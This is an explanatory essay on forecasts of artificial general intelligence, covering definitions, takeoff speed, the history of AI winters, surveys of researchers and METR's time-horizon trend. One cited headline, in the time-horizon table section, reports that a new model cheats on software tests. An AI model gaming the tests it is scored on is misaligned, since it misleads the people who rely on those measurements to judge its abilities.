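# How many years away artificial general intelligence is, and whether it could arrive suddenly

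## What do AGI, timeline, takeoff and AI winter mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Several large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are openly trying to build it. People who study the subject disagree about how far off it is. Some expect it in about two years, some in five, and others in ten or twenty. They also disagree about whether it would arrive gradually or suddenly, a separate question that is often confused with the first. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

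### How high the bar is

OpenAI describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, quotes in its introduction to the debate. "Most" could mean 51% of the work or 95%, and it isn't clear whether physical work, such as repairing a boiler, counts.

Researchers who survey their colleagues ask about a much stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines would not qualify if they fell short on a single task, or if they could do everything a person can but cost ten times the wage.

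The same series of surveys also asks about whole occupations. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 774 respondents when "full automation of labor" would become feasible, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast reached a 50% chance about 70 years later than it did for HLMI, even though the two questions seem nearly the same. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

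The later dates for full automation are more likely to come from the wording and order of the questions than from the time needed for adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Before answering, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to name a later year. If phrasing can move the answer by decades, a forecast is of little use without its definition.

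Some forecasters leave physical work out altogether. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on how to plan under uncertainty about AI, reproduces three forecasts of when AI could replace "99% of current fully remote jobs". A program with no hands can pass that test, so slow progress in robotics need not delay it. Definitions also differ in whom the machine has to match. In the list that Sarma and colleagues compile, one version requires only the level of a typical human in most professions, while another requires the level of the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. (Confusingly, the "typical human" version also goes by the name HLMI.)

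Even when people agree on a definition of AGI, they can mean different things by its arrival. A capable system might first exist inside the company that built it, then spread into ordinary products, and only later measurably change productivity or jobs. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Most timelines from AI researchers are about when the system first exists.

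None of these boundaries is sharp. Forethought compares progress in AI to hikers climbing a mountain into a cloud. No single step takes them inside, but at some point they are plainly in it, and later plainly above it. The cloud is AGI, and the clear air above it is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. On this view, the idea of AGI is most useful while AGI is far off and becomes less useful as it gets close, which may be happening now. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI. The Forethought essay sets a higher bar but acknowledges that the point is debatable.

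### A timeline is a spread of probability

A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AGI arrives. The word suggests one date, but a careful forecaster doesn't have one date. She has a spread of probability over many years. Suppose an invented forecaster divides her confidence like this:

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| year 1 | 3% | 3% |
| year 2 | 8% | 11% |
| year 3 | 12% | 23% |
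| year 4 | 10% | 33% |
| year 5 | 7% | 40% |
| year 6 | 6% | 46% |
| year 7 | 4% | 50% |
| years 8–15 | 20% | 70% |
| years 16–30 | 20% | 90% |
| later, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her most likely year is year 3, which she gives a 12% chance, more than any other single year. But she gives AGI only a 23% chance of arriving by the end of that year, so she thinks it will probably take longer. Her median, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is year 7, even though she gives that year itself only a 4% chance. Her 10th percentile is year 2, when the cumulative chance passes 10%, and her 90th percentile is year 30. She could therefore accurately summarize the same forecast as "three years", "seven years" or "between two and thirty years".

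The lopsided shape is typical. AGI can't arrive in the past, so the early side of the distribution stops at the present, while the late side can extend for decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon, puts his most likely year two years before his median and his 90th percentile after 2050.

According to Forethought's essay, this shape creates a lot of apparent disagreement that isn't real. People worried about AI talk about the early part of the distribution, because so much would be at stake if AGI did arrive early, and more cautious people reply that most of the probability lies later. These statements can both be true of the same distribution. The public also hears any named year as a deadline, and dismisses the forecaster when the year passes without AGI.

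Some of the disagreement is real, though. Forecasters' medians differ, and Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

### When it arrives, and how fast things move

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. It is sudden if it takes months or less and gradual if it takes many years, but people disagree about how to classify durations in between. A timeline is an estimate of when takeoff will start, and takeoff speed refers to how long it lasts.

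Speed matters on the way up to human level too. AI might get there through years of visible improvement, or it might jump there from well below, and a large enough jump could carry it past human level before anyone had used a merely human-level system. A forecast of the date settles none of this. All four combinations are possible:

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | In 2028 a company hands its research over to its own AI, and six months later the resulting systems outclass the best humans in almost every field. | AI catches up with people in one profession after another before 2030, then needs fifteen more years to pull far ahead of them. |
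| Late | Today's methods stall for twenty years, until a small group finds a new one that goes from human level to far beyond it in a single summer. | Shortages of chips and electricity slow everything down, AGI appears in the 2040s, and superintelligence follows in the 2060s. |

The two questions are partly linked. A research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further, would make AGI arrive both sooner and more suddenly. But someone who is confident that AGI is twenty years off can't infer from that alone whether the last stretch will take a decade or a month, so the distant date is reassuring only if people can see AGI approaching.

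### Language models, compute and overhang

Most current forecasts start from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model is essentially an enormous set of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds it text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. The software repeats this across a large part of the internet. Developers then train the model further, for instance by having it attempt mathematics or programming problems and strengthening whatever led to correct answers.

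BlueDot names three ingredients in this process: data, algorithms (the instructions for learning from the data) and compute (computing power). Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make one model, not the speed of that calculation. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Forecasters care about training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because it is far easier to measure than intelligence.

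A paradigm is the basic method by which AI systems get their abilities. Today's paradigm is language models, while the dominant one in the 1980s was handwritten rules. Some researchers think AGI will need another new paradigm.

AI could improve suddenly, even though the supply of chips grows slowly, if there is an overhang: a stock of unused resources, usually computing power, that a new method could exploit at once. Suppose somebody discovers a way of learning that needs a thousandth of the compute that present methods need. If she can get access to existing data centres, she can immediately run her method at a thousand times its minimum scale, without waiting for more chips to be made. Ordinary models create a milder overhang, because training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it.

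### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI, interest in it and expectations of it fall sharply. The name goes back at least to a 1984 panel discussion, whose transcript McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale, playing on the idea of a nuclear winter, described a worst case in which the big government projects fail, every startup folds, and "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He didn't think this was very likely, but much of it had happened by the end of the 1980s.

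Popular histories count two AI winters and date the first from 1974 to 1980. It followed extravagant promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations. Programs at the time mostly worked by searching through possible steps using rules of logic, and on realistic problems the number of possible steps grew far too fast for any computer to handle.

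In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill argued against funding ambitious work on general machine intelligence in a report to Britain's Science Research Council, and many accounts blame him for the collapse of British support. That year the US Congress barred ARPA, the military research agency that had funded the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford, from paying for work without direct military relevance.

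The historian Thomas Haigh thinks the first AI winter is largely a myth. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he shows that membership of the main interest group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. He argues that any funding cuts mainly affected a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. Membership measures interest, not grants, so the figures don't prove that money stayed plentiful, but they make it unlikely that the field was shrinking. If Haigh is right, there has been only one full AI winter, which is little evidence for general claims about what happens when winters end.

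Few people dispute that there was an AI winter in the late 1980s. The boom before it was based on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a skilled professional, and the computer maker DEC boasted that its expert system for configuring orders, together with a related one, saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could converse and reason. Fear of Japan led the US government to spend more, and in 1983 DARPA, ARPA's successor, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving military vehicles as a test case.

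Haigh describes the collapse in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. Companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own systems. DARPA gave up on the autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing funding towards numerical supercomputing. Investors lost interest in the startups. McDermott's prediction about changing names also came true when companies in the 1990s sold much the same rule-based programs as "business logic".

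When this winter ended depends on what you count. *AI winter*, a reference page on the EA Forum discussion site, gives a common answer, 1993, while other accounts extend it to 2000. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Books in 2010 mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling.

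The technology had revived well before that. From 1996, banks' machines read cheques using neural networks (layers of adjustable numbers, the predecessors of today's models), and by the end of the decade home computers could transcribe continuous speech. Researchers usually called such work machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because "AI" had come to mean hand-written rules. Many people date the real turning point to 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

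The date chosen for the end of the winter matters to anyone who thinks that progress surges when a winter ends. If the winter ended in 1993, the boom began nearly twenty years later. If it ended in 2012, the boom began at once, but people are then using the boom itself as evidence that the winter had ended.

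## How many years away is AGI, according to current forecasts?

Forecasts of AGI now range from next year to the second half of the century. In November 2026 the best-known group of short-timeline forecasters moved its main forecast to 2027. The heads of two leading AI companies expect AGI by about 2030, and the forecasting site Metaculus points to the early 2030s. Large groups of researchers and other experts give dates in the 2040s or later.

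Each date belongs to a particular definition, so the table gives the two together. A year standing alone is a median.

| Who | When | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | most likely 2026–2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can do all AI research by itself | probably 2027 |
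| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI, no definition attached | 2028–2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | before November 2026 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including robotic skill | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
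| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | October 2025 | AGI, no definition attached | about 2035 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the pace of science | 2038 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | by early 2026 | full automation of remote work | 2045 |
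| Panel of superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel of AI experts | April–May 2026 | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2098 |

### Around two years

In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was telling The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). What he means by AGI has to be inferred from other remarks. In April he said AI still lacked continuous learning from experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, among other things, so presumably his AGI has all of these. He has also acknowledged that he uses some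 urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. This is a reason not to rely on the exact year, though it doesn't make the estimate insincere.

Amodei sets a higher bar for AGI than most. In remarks from early 2025 that Forethought quotes, he pictures AI as something like a new country full of geniuses, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In January 2026 he predicted more narrowly that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months.

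The newest short forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a very fast research feedback loop, so his forecast is for the start of takeoff. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives a little under a 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He presents this as a disagreement with the project, which implies that the project's figure is at least 50%. Fully automating AI research is a narrower achievement than AGI, because a system could run a laboratory's research and still be unable to do a lawyer's job, though it would greatly help its makers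 close that gap.

These forecasters changed their estimates because of a 5 November report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small speedup. The shortest forecasts therefore rest partly on data that outsiders can't check.

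Older forecasts from the AI Futures Project still circulate, though the project has since dropped them. Its December 2025 model forecast an automated coder, an AI that can take over all the coding work of an AI laboratory, in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, described those dates as a postponement of the original forecast, which was accurate at the time. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gave the forecasters' range for AGI as 2029 to 2032.

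### Five to eight years

Metaculus pools forecasts from its users, about 1,900 of whom have answered this question. In February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By late July the median forecast on Metaculus's own question list was October 2032.

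80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition both too strict and too lax. The definition requires general robotic ability, where progress is slow, so an AI that could do every office job could still fail to meet it. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet all four conditions and be useless for most remote jobs.

Patel's forecast of 2032 was only six years away, and he has moved it earlier since METR's report, although people often count him among the sceptics. His definition depends on whether an AI can learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work, which he thinks present systems can't do.

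In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He means AI intelligent enough to do the jobs, whether or not anyone has yet employed it. His 25% date is in line with the forecasts of people who expect AGI almost at once, and his 75% date with those of people who expect it in twenty years.

### Ten years or more

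Karpathy's estimate is the least reliable of the long ones. In late October 2025 he said that AGI would take another decade. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, new coding agents had impressed Karpathy so much by December that he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. His October forecast is therefore a poor guide to what he thinks now, although the comparison is not itself a new forecast.

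The largest body of evidence for long timelines is the series of researcher surveys that AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run since 2016. AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The respondents' combined forecast gives high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues sampled.

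The 2042 figure comes from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, so it is not the answer of a typical respondent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some people for the year by which they saw a given chance of HLMI, and others for the chance by a given year. The two framings give different results. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing, with the definition held constant, at ten to fifteen years, which is about as long as the wait from now until 2042.

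Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting political and economic events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May. To meet its definition of AGI, an AI must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

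### What the panel's 2050 means

The institute asked two questions. How likely is it that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists? And if that happens, in what year? The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that there is no agreed AGI this century, and putting it beside an ordinary median is a mistake. A comparable figure comes from multiplying the two:

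chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, or 40%

Assuming that AGI comes before 2100, the experts also gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% again lowers these to about 20% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). This is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so their median without that assumption is around 2057. The superforecasters also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so they give it about a 40% chance by 2047.

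These figures are approximate, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be the expert in the middle on the other. Take an invented panel of three:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Cal | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 24%. The two figures would match if ranking the forecasters by how confident they are of AGI put them in the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. Forecasters on a real panel probably fit that pattern better than Cal does, so 40% is a reasonable estimate.

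The panel's experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as agriculture did, or even as much as the rise of humans, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Either they think AI can transform the world without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, in which case 2050 is a late estimate for practical purposes, or they didn't check one answer against the other.

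### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the researchers' dates for all tasks and for all occupations has narrowed from about 70 years in the 2023 survey to 56. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though different definitions and phrasing may account for part of it.

A half-century wait to make full use of AI that can do every task is hard to defend as a prediction. In thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether the 2023 respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they do, and then not put it to full use for several generations. For part of that time, the AI would also be doing the AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, the same respondents gave about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once machines could do every task, which makes the wait even stranger.

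One possible explanation is that people will keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, for humans. But then the date for "every task" should be later too.

Another possible explanation is that the date for automating all occupations depends on the slowest one. The researchers' answers about their own work are evidence against this. In 2023, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, while the combined forecast was that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. The forecast was late even for this single occupation, which respondents know well, so waiting for the slowest occupation can't explain the late date. The most likely cause is therefore the wording and order of the questions, and neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much trust as a precise date.

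### How wide one person's forecast is

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast put 2028 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave a 27% chance of its arriving by then, and his median was 2030. His 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to past 2050. Ranges for superintelligence were wider. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

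In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord uses ranges like these to argue that most people should have a broad distribution covering both short and long timelines. Well-informed people from several fields have looked at the evidence for years and still disagree, and when two equally good judges disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of the experts are very unsure themselves. Every leading estimate that Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Ord's own interval runs from three years to a hundred.

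A broad forecast is still informative. Ord converts Kokotajlo's spring distribution into American presidential terms: a 28% chance during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term, the next one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord compares ministers who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks ministers can't wait for the experts to agree, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events have begun.

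Ord's advice for later arrival dates is less familiar. If AGI comes in 2035, it may arrive under a president nobody is now thinking about, with different companies in the lead and perhaps China ahead in chips, so plans tailored to the politics of 2026 will be out of date. Slow projects also keep more of their value than people in a hurry assume. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so considering only that risk, a book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

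Ord's argument is strongest for onlookers. People with good private evidence have less reason to defer to the crowd, and a blend of everyone's forecasts mixes outdated ones with recent ones. It also matters whether the experts are equally good judges, which Ord more or less assumes. But the events of November 2026 mostly support him. In the spring, Kokotajlo put the chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 at only about 10%, and a few months later he expected the intelligence explosion itself in 2027. Mowshowitz, who finds 2027 quite possible, complains that many people who shortened their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. He rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows or that fails if 2027 passes uneventfully. This is very nearly Ord's position, although Mowshowitz has much shorter timelines.

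### Why the dates differ

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than any argument about AI, and it accounts for almost all of the gap between 2042 and 2098. Metaculus also asks about "weakly general" AI, and in July the median forecast for that question was August 2028, four years earlier than for the stricter one. Asking when AI will be used rather than when it will exist can add another decade. Alexander sees only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

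But differences in definition don't explain why the expert panel's forecast is so late. HLMI includes physical work and the panel's definition of AGI doesn't, so the panel's forecast should be earlier than the HLMI forecast. It was later even before the correction to 2057. The panel also requires that the system be on sale and that most panellists agree it counts, which might add a few years, but hardly fifteen. Even among forecasts limited to office or remote work, the medians range from 2032 (Patel) to 2057 (the panel), with Alexander at 2034 and Erdil at 2045.

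Much of the remaining difference between forecasts comes from who answered and when. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also want to attract investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than these leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years". Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. Academic researchers know the technology but aren't necessarily skilled at forecasting. Opinion within a community can be surprisingly uniform. When 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey in February 2026, about half of them gave median dates for AGI between roughly 2032 and 2037. By contrast, among the published researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle half of the answers about full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120.

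Even among AI researchers, forecasts can differ widely from one survey to another. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in the first days of October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, about two thirds in total. The sample is small and the definition is easier to meet than HLMI, but the researchers in the larger survey answered almost two years earlier, before much of the progress that changed Hassabis's mind.

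Some of the disagreement would remain even if all forecasters answered the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra all estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were far apart. In November 2026, while the AI Futures Project was moving its date to 2027, the writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. As a rough judgement, people who mean about the same thing by AGI and have studied the question closely still differ by ten to fifteen years. Much of that difference depends on whether success on tests carries over to ordinary work, and on how much AI can speed up its own development.

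## Why do some people expect AGI in two to five years?

The main argument for AGI within two to five years is that a recent trend will continue. Since 2019, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled every few months. If the doubling continues, AI will go from two-day tasks to year-long tasks, possibly before 2030. An AI that could carry out year-long software projects could probably do most of the work of an AI laboratory, and perhaps most other office work. Critics doubt the measurements, the future pace of doubling, or the assumption that progress in software will extend to other work.

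### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, with difficulty expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The AI itself is usually several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt.

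Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then made more than 800 timed attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the time instead. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

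chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

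A hypothetical model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks would have a β of about 0.86 (using natural logarithms). The curve would give it a 64% chance of success on a half-hour task, 36% on a two-hour task and 12% on a ten-hour task. A model with a one-hour horizon can therefore be expected to fail some tasks shorter than an hour and complete some longer ones.

### How fast the horizon is growing

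The table shows some of the models that have led the series. The first figure is from Kwa and colleagues, and the next four are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 is from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Mythos Preview is from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

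| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

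METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so the January figures for the middle four models are no longer exact. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The last figure in the table is already at that limit.

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. With the new tasks, METR got 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the speed-up comes from the change in tasks. On the new set, one version of GPT-4 scored 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which makes the line between them steeper. The old tasks gave 109 days for the period since 2024, so the recent doubling time is shorter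 than seven months on either set.

People disagree about whether the fast pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that a company can expand reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, in which a model practises on problems) very quickly while it uses little of the company's computing power, but that once it takes a sizable share, it can't grow much faster than the total.

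The slowdown hadn't appeared by spring. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older pace implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours with more than half the year left.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks progress by combining models' scores on many tests, in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. A statistical procedure estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so a model gains most by doing well on tests that other models fail. Harder tests can replace those that become too easy, provided that some models have taken both. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate.

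Naam reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, although a point doesn't represent any particular amount of work. By that rule, a gain of fifteen points a year would mean the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months.

This is some support for a four-month doubling time, but less than two fully independent measurements would give. The rule of thumb comes from models METR had measured, and most tests in the index, like METR's, have clear right answers. If both measures miss the same kind of difficulty, they will agree and both be misleading.

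### From a doubling time to a date

Anyone who accepts a doubling time can turn it into a date with one formula:

months needed = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present)

The number of doublings between the present horizon and the target is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Going from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings, and to a working year (2,000 hours) about 7.

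| Doubling time | To a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |
| 12 months | 41 months | 84 months |

Counting from spring 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a working year in the summer of 2028, the spring of 2030 or the spring of 2033. The two-year and five-year views share a starting point and a target but assume different paces. METR hasn't measured a doubling time as long as 12 months over any of the periods above, so the 12-month row represents a future slowdown, for instance from limits on money, chips and electricity near 2030. The doubling time would have to be nearly three years for the working year to be twenty years away.

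The starting point matters less. Naam says that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the capabilities index to estimate that the best models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 35 hours instead of 16 saves just over one doubling.

The choice of a working month as the target is harder to justify. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees take about that long to learn enough about a company to be useful. An AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does. Kwa and colleagues also say a month-long horizon on software tasks wouldn't by itself be AGI.

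Experts who expect AGI late seem to reject the trend well before it reaches month-long tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks. When the survey began in April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, so even a seven-month doubling time gives September 2027. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030. The institute notes that before the survey closed, METR had added Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Either the experts expect the trend to slow sharply almost at once, or many of them hadn't calculated what it implies.

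### Why the trend might continue

Extrapolating a trend requires some reason to think its causes will continue. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because he expected four sources of progress to continue until at least 2028.

The first was larger-scale training on text. Companies were using about four times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms made that power about three times as effective, so effective computing power grew about twelvefold a year. The second was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which had begun to work well only in 2024. It was still cheap, so companies could spend perhaps a thousand times more on it. Developers could also let a model reason for longer before it answers, and build agents by giving a model a memory, tools and a procedure for working through a plan.

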